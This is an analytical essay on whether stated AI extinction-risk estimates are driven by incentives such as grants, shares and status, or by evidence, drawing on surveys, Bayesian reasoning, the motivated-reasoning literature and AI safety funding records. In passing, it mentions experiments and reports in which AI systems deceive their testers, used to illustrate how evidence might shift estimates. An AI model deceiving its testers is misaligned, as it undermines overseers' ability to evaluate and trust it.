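# Testing whether AI risk estimates follow incentives or evidence

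## The charge that incentives inflate AI risk estimates, and the rival explanations

An AI risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe outcome, such as humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. People who follow AI closely give estimates ranging from tiny fractions of 1% to 80% and more. There are no past cases to check these estimates against, and the arguments behind them are long, technical and disputed. Readers who cannot settle the arguments often turn to the easier question of what the person giving the estimate stands to gain from it.

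The incentive-inflation hypothesis is the claim that risk estimates are higher than the evidence warrants because the people who give them gain from high numbers. Critics mostly apply it to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, and to AI companies whose leaders warn about their own products. The claim is about cause and effect, so showing that someone gains from a high number, or that they are sincere, does not settle whether it is true.

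### The charge

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made this charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), a Halloween letter in the company's newsletter, The Batch. He listed several direct incentives to overstate AI risk. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that release their models openly. Some entrepreneurs have used the danger to excite investors, reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm also brings cheap publicity, and it lets companies present their own products as the safe ones and legislators pose as the public's protectors. Finally, someone who persuades lawmakers to impose compliance duties can then sell compliance services. Ng cited a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law, as an example of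 this conflict of interest.

All of these are reasons to say alarming things, but Ng also described how a person might come to believe them. He had seen people begin with mild statements, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist over time. After a few such steps, he wrote, "commitment and consistency bias" makes people feel bound to stay in line with what they have already said.

In 2023, a commenter made a blunter version of the charge in an online discussion of a forecasting tournament in which AI experts had given higher risk estimates than professional-grade forecasters. The commenter attributed the gap to money and status, arguing that AI safety workers owe their jobs and their whole place in society to the risk being high, and so have a strong incentive to make it look high.

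The two versions concern different people. Most of Ng's beneficiaries are companies, founders and politicians, while the commenter had salaried researchers in mind. Evidence about the staff of a small non-profit is therefore little help in judging a company that lobbies for rules to hobble its rivals, and vice versa.

By autumn 2026 the charge was aimed mainly at AI companies. Their leaders had begun to call for a coordinated slowdown in AI progress, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, with a public warning that drew more than 24 million views. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. The science writer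 Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who thinks the charge is plainly false, sorted it into three alleged motives: hyping the product, distracting the public from near-term harms, and regulatory capture, meaning rules so strict that only a few well-connected companies may build AI.

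The complaint about distraction is a separate one about where public attention goes. It could be fair even if every risk estimate were accurate. It supports the incentive-inflation hypothesis only if the wish to distract also raises the estimates.

### The first replies

The most direct reply is that safety work is a poor way to get rich. Another participant in the 2023 discussion was baffled by talk of giant incentives, since anyone who wanted wealth or fame could find many better careers. This is a good answer to the idea that people enter the field for the money, but a weaker one to the idea that the field changes people once they are in it. A researcher who has spent eight years on AI risk may earn less than a friend at a bank and still have a great deal to lose if the risk turns out to be small. How much depends on what else that researcher could do. One defender argued that safety organisations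 employ people whose skills are in wide demand, so losing a job would not be a disaster, but conceded that status was a more reasonable worry than job security.

Another reply is that AI developers gain from low estimates, which bring them customers, lighter regulation and a better public image. Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. One can't infer from this alone that LeCun's view follows his interests, or from a grant alone that a safety researcher's does. An explanation based on incentives that fits both of them equally well can't show which one is mistaken.

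Alexander's replies rest partly on dates. Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast host that he worked mainly on safety and feared an arms race between developers. Amodei held these beliefs years before he founded Anthropic, so the company cannot have caused them. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that executives made up the danger to sell a product. It doesn't rule out that his estimate has since risen further than the evidence supports, or that he was influenced by rewards that already existed in 2013, such as standing among like-minded people. Alexander adds that researchers with no company ties are as worried as those who have them,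 and that several people gave up valuable shares to speak freely.

Ng qualified his list by writing that any one person's motives are hard to guess, which is why he usually argues about a policy's effects rather than people's motives. He also acknowledged that he strongly favours the AI community and open source.

### Four ways to arrive at 30%

Suppose a researcher named Ana works for a grant-funded non-profit. An interviewer asks her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably severe this century, and she says 30%. (Ana and all her numbers are invented.) At least four histories could explain her answer.

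In one, Ana privately thinks the figure is 10% but says 30%, because her funders will read the interview and a larger number makes her work look more urgent. This is strategic overstatement, and it leaves a gap between what Ana says in public and what she would tell a close friend or bet her own money on. People can also understate their concern in public. In the posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, Coxon wrote that the fear inside AI companies is "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their wording in the press to sound sensible. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, which outsiders cannot easily check. If it is accurate, some insiders feel more pressure to understate than to overstate.

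In another version of Ana's history, she believes what she says. She started with an estimate of 10%. Over the following years, colleagues praised her most worrying essays and invitations followed. She got into the habit of scrutinizing reassuring papers and readily accepting alarming ones, and now she sincerely thinks the risk is 30%. Psychologists call this motivated belief, which means holding a belief sincerely but partly because it is rewarding. Ng's story of praise and escalation fits this explanation. An anonymous questionnaire would reveal if Ana were overstating her estimate, but it would not reveal motivated belief, because her private and public estimates are the same.

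Or perhaps Ana said 30% as a student, before anyone paid her, and has never changed her mind, while her classmates who said 2% went into other work. This is selection, in which groups come to differ because people with certain views join or leave, without anyone changing their view. Selection can produce large gaps. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 graduates put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If one in five of the worried graduates goes into AI safety, and one in a hundred of the others does, the field gains 20 people who say 30% and 9 who say 2%. The newcomers' average is about 21%, more than four times the average among all the graduates, even though salaries did not influence anyone's estimate.

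The commenter who complained about incentives in 2023 also made this point, adding that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts. Somebody replied that selection could also lower the average estimate among general forecasters, since those who came to think the risk was substantial may have left for safety work. Selection can therefore explain why two groups disagree, but it doesn't show which is nearer the truth, because the worried graduates may have been gloomy by temperament or may have read more about the risk.

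The remaining possibility is that Ana learned something. Evidence-driven updating means changing an estimate in proportion to what new information shows, and probability theory gives the proportion exactly. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Write each probability as odds, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

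A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and 30% to odds of 3 to 7. To move from 10% to 30%, Ana needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of (3/7) ÷ (1/9), or about 3.9. This means the evidence must be nearly four times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. A series of experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers might be strong enough, depending largely on how often systems that will turn out to be harmless would do the same. People who agree on every fact can disagree about the likelihood ratio, and a good part of the real dispute over AI risk comes from such disagreements.

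Real cases will often have several causes. Evidence might have moved Ana from 10% to 20%, her colleagues' approval might have added another five points, and she might have rounded up to 30% for the interviewer. In that case the incentive-inflation hypothesis is true of her and accounts for half of the rise. It is usually more useful to ask how many points each cause contributes.

### From incentive to influence to error

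An incentive can exist without changing a person's risk estimate. Ana's grant may run for three years whatever she says. Her funder may care more about careful work than frightening conclusions, or she may value a reputation for accuracy more than the next grant. She may also have incentives not to exaggerate, for example if wild numbers would make her look foolish to academics whose respect she wants.

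Some critics suspect that AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future, shapes its questions to suit its funders. Katja Grace, who leads the project, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that money for such surveys has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, to attract people who otherwise wouldn't take part, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias only to reintroduce it for the funder's sake. The payments support her case because outsiders can see them. The ease of funding is more ambiguous, since funders may have been generous because they liked the results.

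A biased person can still be right, because bias is a fault in how someone reaches a conclusion, and whether the conclusion is correct depends on the world. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery, but some of that surgeon's patients do need it. Ana's estimate could even be biased upwards and still be too low. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, warrants 40%. Ana misreads it and gets 20%, and then her wish for approval lifts her estimate to 30%, which is closer to the correct figure. Conclusive proof that incentives influence safety researchers would therefore justify giving their estimates less weight as testimony, but it would not weaken their arguments or show that the risk is small.

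### Who has been asked

Most of the numbers in this dispute come from four sources. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is AI Impacts' repeated survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, polled the AI safety leaders due to attend it. In the table, a superforecaster is a person whom organisers chose for an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

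| Source | Who answers | When | Do the same people return? | Nearest thing to a record of income source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Authors at leading AI venues: 352, then 738, 2,778 and 1,580 | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Some may, but it is not a panel | Industry or academia |
| XPT | 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | June to October 2022 | Yes, within the tournament | Field of expertise |
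| LEAP | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Monthly since June 2025, for three years | Yes | Profession and type of employer |
| Leaders' survey | 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | No | None published |

None of the four sorts people by who pays for their work, which is the information most needed to test whether incentives inflate AI risk estimates.

For ESPAI, AI Impacts contacts everyone it can reach who has published at a chosen set of venues. The first two rounds covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, contacted about 20,000 people, and offered $50 for a completed survey; 15% responded. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid attracting worried researchers in particular. Each respondent was randomly assigned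 one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about any cause involving future AI advances, another only about human inability to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years.

The survey's questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, which is a great advantage for tracking opinion, but the respondents have changed. If the typical answer changes between two rounds, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have answered. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2024 round, extends the series but leaves the same ambiguity.

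Most ESPAI respondents are not the people the critics accuse. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called the topic a particular interest. Grace treats that as a rough ceiling on the share who work in AI safety. Most of the rest do research on AI itself, and any professional stake they have is in the technology going well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could push risk estimates in either direction, because someone who expects powerful AI soon may therefore expect more benefit or more danger.

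The XPT was a smaller and much more intensive exercise. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of experts or superforecasters, and then worked in teams that mixed the two, revising their forecasts along the way. This let the organisers see how discussion changed estimates over several months. The experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear weapons and biology. It is unclear how many of the AI experts earned their living from safety work. One person in the 2023 discussion thought that many of them had considered extinction no more than an ordinary AI researcher has, but later became less sure.

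LEAP is the only one of the four that keeps surveying the same people for years. At its launch, the expert panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy members had quite different employers, including RAND, Brookings and the AI Now Institute.

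LEAP's drawback is that its first three rounds dealt with AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption rather than catastrophic risk. The institute has tended to study that risk in separate projects, though some risk questions are due in later rounds. One of LEAP's headline questions is also easy to misread. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each of three descriptions of AI progress as the closest match to reality. A predicted share of 30% does not mean a 30% probability that the description will be the closest match, and the institute reworded its report in November 2025 after readers pointed this out.

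The leaders' survey comes closest to covering the people the critics target. Its organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They also asked for an AGI timeline, defined as the year by which respondents saw an even chance of a system able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts sets a higher bar in ESPAI, asking when machines will outperform people at every task, so the dates from the two surveys are not comparable.

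The 59 are the attendees who agreed to have their answers published. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, and had given them memos by central proponents of those ideas. An organiser accepted the point about selection as fair for an event on existential risk, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Almost everyone in the sample had probably concluded that the danger was serious and built a career on it. Selection, motivated belief and sound reading of the evidence would each produce a high average in such a group, and a single round of anonymous answers cannot distinguish between them.

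## Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

An observation can help tell the four explanations apart only if it is likely under some of them and unlikely under others. Explanations based on incentives also need to be specific, because a vague enough one can account for any estimate.

### A story that works in reverse

In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a 2023 forum thread about the XPT, one participant objected that incentives could equally explain low estimates, since AI developers gain from them. The participant added that the same argument could be made about nuclear war or climate change, and thought an explanation "so easy to vary" was a bad one. They accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might account for some of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but wanted further evidence.

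The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, described the same fault in the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Freud's theory could explain the crime by repression and the rescue by sublimation. Adler's could explain both by saying that the men felt inferior and needed to prove that they dared to act. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would fail to explain, and he came to see this as their weakness. Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have failed if astronomers had found no such shift.

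The incentive charge can easily become untestable, as Popper thought Adler's theory was. If Ana, the invented researcher who puts the risk at 30%, raises her estimate, a critic can say she is pleasing her funders. If she lowers it, the critic can say she wants academics to respect her, and if she leaves it alone, that she is protecting her reputation for consistency. Any of these explanations may be true, but a critic who would accept all of them has learned nothing from what Ana did. To avoid this problem, Popper argued that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He did not think that untestable theories were worthless, and he believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. An untestable charge against AI safety researchers could also be true, but evidence could not support it.

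To avoid the objection, a critic has to specify whose incentive affects the estimates, in which direction, by how much and how quickly.

A prediction about whose estimates follow incentives also has to specify the reward, because grants, company shares and the respect of colleagues reach different people. A critic who starts with salaries and switches to status when the salary data don't fit has changed the hypothesis.

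Company leaders are the group whose bias is hardest to predict. Ng listed reasons for them to exaggerate the danger, while the forum objector gave reasons for them to play it down. A critic may predict either, but has to choose a direction for each group before looking at the estimates, which makes the objection testable. If incentives move estimates, then the estimates of people who gain from high numbers and those of people who gain from low ones should move further apart when both groups see the same evidence. The remark about nuclear war suggests another check, since specialists whose careers depend on that danger should show a similar pattern.

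The size of the effect is easier to compare in odds than in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 6% multiplies the odds by more than six, while a rise from 40% to 45% multiplies them by about 1.2. The effect must also be large enough to stand out from the effects of wording. One participant in the forum thread cited a result in the XPT's report in which rephrasing the question lowered the public's estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Someone comparing two surveys with different wording could easily mistake such a change for an effect of money.

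The expected delay between a rise in funding and a rise in risk estimates depends on the mechanism. Strategic overstatement can start at the next interview, whereas motivated belief of the kind Ng described builds up over repeated rounds of praise. Selection takes at least as long as hiring. A critic who doesn't specify the delay can match almost any rise in estimates to some earlier rise in funding.

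The incentive explanation could make two falsifiable predictions, given here with invented numbers. First, within 12 months of a doubling in AI safety grants, people paid from those grants will raise their anonymous odds of catastrophe by at least half, compared with equally well-informed people paid from other sources. Second, within 12 months of a doubling in an AI company's share price, employees who hold its shares will lower their odds by at least a third, compared with similar people who hold none.

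### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts about observations that people might cite as evidence that incentives inflate estimates. The same predictions apply in the opposite direction to people who gain from low estimates.

| Observation | Strategic overstatement | Motivated belief | Selection | Evidence-driven updating | What one learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
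| Estimates rise after a funding surge | Yes, in public | Yes, after a delay | Yes, in the group average, as the money pays for worried recruits | Yes, if the same AI progress moved donors and researchers | All agree, so nothing |
| Estimates fall after people leave the field | Yes, quickly | Yes, slowly, if the rewards stop | No, leavers gave lower numbers all along | No, any fall comes before the exit and may cause it | A good deal, with dated estimates from before and after |
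| Funded people give higher estimates than unfunded people with similar views | Yes in public, no in private | Yes in both | Yes, if the groups already differed in some unmeasured way | Yes, if funded people have seen more evidence | All can agree on a gap, so nothing from the gap alone |
| Estimates respond to alarming news but not to reassuring news | Yes, in public | Yes, in private too | Not in any one person, but possibly in the average, if reassured people leave | No, unless the reassuring news was weak or expected | Something, if people rated the news beforehand |
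| Past forecasts err toward alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people prone to overestimating joined | No, over many unrelated questions | Whether evidence alone is enough, but not which other cause is at work |

A rise in risk estimates after a funding surge is the easiest observation for critics to find, but the least useful for telling the explanations apart. An impressive new AI system can frighten researchers and donors in the same month, which makes it a confounder, a common cause of the rise in both money and estimates. More detailed records would help. If the same people raise their own estimates in a panel survey, selection can't be the whole explanation. If they do so anonymously, neither can overstatement to please an audience. Motivated belief and evidence-driven updating would both still be possible explanations.

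Comparing funded with unfunded people looks more promising, but the results depend on what counts as "similar views". A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* drew a parallel with philosophers of religion. Most of them are theists, but believers are more likely to choose the subject, so this is little evidence of what philosophers in general think. In the thread about the XPT, a participant pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, against 9% of the superforecasters. A fair comparison therefore seems to need people with the same history of attendance. But if Ana started going to meetups after she took her job, the approval she found there is part of the incentive, and matching people on attendance would hide some of its effect. Researchers would therefore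 need to know whether people started attending before or after they took the job.

Researchers would learn more from finding no gap between funded and unfunded people's public estimates than from finding one. Both incentive effects should raise funded people's public estimates, so equal estimates in a large, well-matched sample would count against a sizeable effect of either kind.

People can have innocent reasons for reacting lopsidedly to news. The economists Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that it may be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believes, because the information itself seems implausible. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can give this reason for dismissing a frightening experiment, as can someone at 60% who dismisses a comforting one. A single lopsided reaction is therefore weak evidence, but a long series of estimates allows better tests of whether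 rises and falls balance out.

Forecasting errors are useful to study because the outcomes are known, but they are hard to count. Ten forecasts that depended on how fast language models would improve can all be wrong for the same reason, which makes them closer to one error than to ten.

### How much an observation is worth

Likelihood ratios make these judgements explicit. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses, that incentives drive the changes in AI safety researchers' estimates and that evidence does. All the probabilities below are invented.

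| What happens | Probability if incentives drive estimates | Probability if evidence does | Likelihood ratio | Even odds on incentives become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates rise with funding | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 4 to 3, or 57% |
| Estimates do not rise with funding | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 to 2, or 33% |
| Estimates fall on good news while funding rises | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1 to 3, or 25% |
| Estimates do not fall on good news while funding rises | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 1, or 67% |

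Even under the evidence hypothesis, estimates have a 0.6 probability of rising with funding, because AI progress often increases both, so seeing them rise barely changes the odds. Good news about AI risk during a funding boom is a far more useful test, because researchers who follow the evidence will probably lower their estimates, while those who follow incentives have a reason not to. If the estimates fall, the odds on the incentive hypothesis drop to a third of what they were. If they don't fall, the odds double.

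About four cases of risk estimates rising with funding would cancel out one case of estimates falling after good news, since 1.33 to the fourth power is a little over 3. The four cases would have to be independent, so four surveys during the same funding boom would be much weaker evidence.

A critic may reply that 0.6 is too high, and that estimates guided by evidence would rise with funding only 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2.7, making a rise fairly good evidence of an incentive effect. People can check how often expert opinion and research budgets rise together in other fields, so this disagreement is more useful than one about Ana's character. Both sides would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as good news. Otherwise, if the estimates didn't fall, a critic could call any result reassuring after the fact.

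### When distrust looks like motive

The most serious difficulty for these tests comes from research on climate opinion. US Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a main cause of climate change. A popular explanation is that Republicans reject the science to protect a conclusion they prefer. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, the political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that nearly all the data fit equally well with the explanation that people want accurate beliefs but disagree about which sources to trust.

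In their model, a person has a best guess about some question and a degree of confidence in it. A report arrives, and the person decides how credible it is. The guess then changes as follows:

new guess = old guess + weight × (what the report indicates − old guess)

The weight a person gives a report lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the report seems credible and smaller when the person was already confident. A motivated reader gives a report a low weight because of its conclusion, but a reader who only wants to be accurate may give it the same weight because they generally distrust scientists. If they started from the same guess, they end with the same belief, so we can't tell from their answers before and after reading the report which of them was motivated.

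Even striking results have this ambiguity. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change moved everyone except well-informed Republicans. Those Republicans may have been defending their beliefs, or they may have already had little confidence in climate scientists. Zhou gave Republicans eight different messages in favour of government action, and three of them reduced support for it. Stubbornness could explain this, but Druckman and McGrath argue that a listener who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable and has opposing interests can reasonably do the opposite of what the speaker advises.

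The same confusion can arise with AI risk. Suppose that Ana gives little weight to an AI company's report that its model is safe, because she thinks companies publish only their best results. Ben gives little weight to a non-profit's report that models deceive their testers, because he thinks the testers contrived the situation. Neither changes their estimate, but this could be because they distrust the source, not because they have a motive to keep the estimate where it is. Varying the source would help tell the two explanations apart. If distrust explains Ana's response, a reassuring result from a safety organisation she trusts should lower her risk estimate, perhaps more than usual, since Druckman and McGrath note that a source can gain credibility by saying the opposite of what people expect of it. If she finds new faults in reassuring results whoever publishes them, motive becomes the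 better explanation.

The suspicion that risk estimates follow incentives is one of the beliefs that set these weights. Druckman and McGrath observe that people trust scientists less when they suspect an ulterior motive, which gives interested parties a reason to encourage suspicion, for instance by pointing to funding. A critic who dismisses safety research because of who pays for it may sincerely doubt the research or may want to reach that conclusion. Outsiders face the same problem in judging the critic as in judging Ana.

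Druckman and McGrath also warn that survey answers and beliefs can differ, since respondents who think that polls influence policy may exaggerate to sway it. They conclude only that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare, and they admit that they may have looked for ambiguous evidence themselves.

Even an experiment may not tell the explanations apart. In one common design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but tell some people that its conclusion favours their party and others that it doesn't. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that designs like this often can't support conclusions about motive, because a reader who rates the unwelcome version lower may just find its result less plausible. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motives themselves,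 which he thinks earlier experiments had not cleanly done.

### Little's formal work

The political scientist Andrew Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, shows mathematically why motive and evidence are so easy to confuse. He models a person who wants to stay close to what the evidence supports but also finds some conclusions more pleasant to believe. The best compromise is to multiply the probability of each possibility by e^v, where e is about 2.718 and v measures how pleasant that belief is, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With only two possibilities, catastrophe or no catastrophe, this becomes:

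distorted odds = odds the evidence supports × e^v

Here v is how much more the person likes believing that the catastrophe will happen than believing that it won't. Someone who doesn't want a catastrophe can still have a positive v if the belief gives them a sense of purpose or the company of people they admire.

This is the rule for evidence-driven updating, with e^v in place of the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 would take Ana from 10% to 30%, and so would a motive with v equal to 1.35, because e^1.35 is also about 3.9.

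Together with the economist Salvatore Nunnari, Little has looked for a way around this. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain that nobody can judge whether a change of belief was rational without knowing the true likelihood ratio of the information. Some experimenters, including Michael Thaler, get around this with artificial signals for which the correct response is known. Little and Nunnari wanted to use realistic information, so they relied on the order in which people learn things. For a rational learner, two independent pieces of evidence add up:

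log new odds = log old odds + log likelihood ratio A + log likelihood ratio B

The sum of A and B is the same in either order. If A gives someone a reason to want a particular conclusion, though, it may change how they treat B, but only if A comes first.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans saw real ballot propositions, with politicians' endorsements either before or after a reason for or against. Support was almost 12 percentage points higher when the endorsement came from a participant's own party rather than the other party. This effect was no larger when the endorsement came first. That null result is informative because the estimate was precise enough to make an extra effect of even one point unlikely.

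In the second experiment, they assigned another 1,500 people to argue for or against propositions. When people learned their side before reading the information, those arguing in favour were nearly 12 points more supportive than those arguing against. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about 7 points. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how people took in the facts. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

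Safety advocates, AI company spokespeople and public sceptics also argue for a position. Researchers could build on the experiment by comparing people who took a public side before studying the evidence with people who studied the same evidence first. This comparison would need care because real advocates choose their side, while the experiment's participants were randomly assigned one and argued it for only a few minutes.

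*Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters who want to think well of a particular politician. The voters' beliefs diverge and become less sensitive to how the politician performs. By analogy, a forecaster with a strong motive to believe a particular conclusion should react less to developments in AI than one without such a motive. Divergence alone would not be enough to show motivated reasoning, because differences in trust can also produce it.

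Motives may also shape whom people trust. Little argues in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* that a wish to believe one thing can distort beliefs about related things. Someone who favours a politician, for example, may come to think badly of the newspapers that criticise them. If company researchers' findings threaten Ana's conclusion, she might likewise decide that the researchers are careless. Her distrust would be real, but the motive would have produced it. To find out whether her distrust arose this way, someone would have to ask her how much she trusts various sources before they publish.

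The same precaution works for the news itself. Lilley and Wheaton compared how people changed their beliefs when they received information and when they only imagined receiving it. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people changed their beliefs less when the information was real, especially when it was unfavourable to their side. A survey could ask Ana today how far a particular reassuring experiment would lower her estimate. If she predicts a drop from 30% to 20%, but the real result lowers her estimate only to 28%, she has to explain the eight-point difference. She may have a good reason, such as flaws in the real experiment that she had not imagined.

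Even with all these precautions, the tests would miss a motive that raised Ana's starting estimate but doesn't influence how she treats new information, because she would react to every later result exactly as an unbiased person with the same starting point would. Little and Nunnari call this kind of motivated reasoning "nearly impossible to detect by any design". They consider it less harmful in the long run, because people with different motives will eventually converge as information accumulates. But governments and companies may have to make their most important decisions about AI risk well before that happens.

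## Do estimates rise and fall with funding?

Donors gave AI safety a few million dollars a year in the mid-2010s, and will probably give well over a billion in 2026. If money inflates risk estimates, the estimates of people who depend on that money should rise and fall with it. But progress in AI can raise both funding and estimates, so the informative cases are those where funding changed for reasons unrelated to AI, and only for some people.

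### How the test would work

A researcher would start with funders' own records and work out how much money AI safety received each year. The next step is to find sudden changes and date each one from the day recipients heard about it, since people can react to news about next year's salary long before any money moves. Then the researcher chooses two groups. People in the exposed group depend on the money, while people in the unexposed group follow the same news about AI but earn their living in some other way. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

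effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose a funder closes, and over the next year its grantees' average risk estimate goes from 30% to 32%. Looked at alone, this suggests that losing money made them slightly more worried. But suppose university researchers with no safety grants went from 12% to 17% over the same year. The grantees then rose by three points less than the comparison group, which is what the incentive-inflation hypothesis predicts for people who have lost a reward. (These numbers are invented, and with groups that start this far apart, changes in log odds would be a fairer comparison than changes in points.)

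The calculation assumes that both groups' estimates would have changed by the same amount if the funder had stayed open. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher with several earlier surveys can at least check whether the two groups' estimates used to change by similar amounts.

Financial incentives could make estimates either rise or fall with funding. A researcher who loses a grant no longer has to please that funder, but needs a new one and may have more reason to sound urgent. In memos for their February 2026 summit, AI safety leaders broadly agreed that the field is now short of talent rather than money. If they are right, good researchers can get grants without exaggerating, and the financial incentive to do so is weakest when funding is plentiful. A critic therefore has to decide before testing this whether having money or needing it inflates estimates.

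### The funding record

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest donor for most of the field's history. Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supply most of its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has also given steadily.

The table combines three records. The narrow series for Open Philanthropy comes from *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field compiled from 323 dated events. The wider series comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and includes security and field-building (training and recruiting people). SFF reported its own totals, which are collected in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform for public grantmaking.

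| Year | Open Philanthropy, technical safety only | Coefficient Giving, wider total | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | | |
| 2016 | $6.6m | | |
| 2017 | $43.2m | | |
| 2021 | $81.7m | | |
| 2023 | | | $33m |
| 2024 | About $28m | $168m | $41m |
| 2025 | | $351m | $35m |
| 2026 | | Over $1bn expected | $64m |

The two figures for 2024 describe the same donor, but one is six times the other. The narrow series shows funding falling by about two thirds between 2021 and 2024, while the wider series shows it more than doubling in the following year. A critic could support almost any story by switching between the two, so researchers have to choose a series before they look at the risk estimates.

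Single grants also distort the funding totals for the early years. A $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of the 2017 total, but there is little reason to expect it to have made researchers elsewhere more alarmed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, which a yearly series can record as one large amount or as five smaller ones. The most important date for the centre's staff may be when they have to ask for a renewal.

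Manifund's funder-by-funder table gives the best overall picture of funding in recent years. Its entries total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Both sums are rough. Some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving pays an organisation that then makes its own grants. The second-largest entry for 2026 is an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its grants in this area. The table also leaves out governments, which have become major funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes about $159 million to the UK's AI Security Institute and its predecessor, and $74 million to ARIA, another British public agency.

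Public grant databases are least reliable for the latest years. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* pointed out that the database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. According to Manifund, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. The public database also omits the organisation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research group called Resolution. Anyone using these records would need to save a dated copy and not assume that a dip in the latest year is a real cut.

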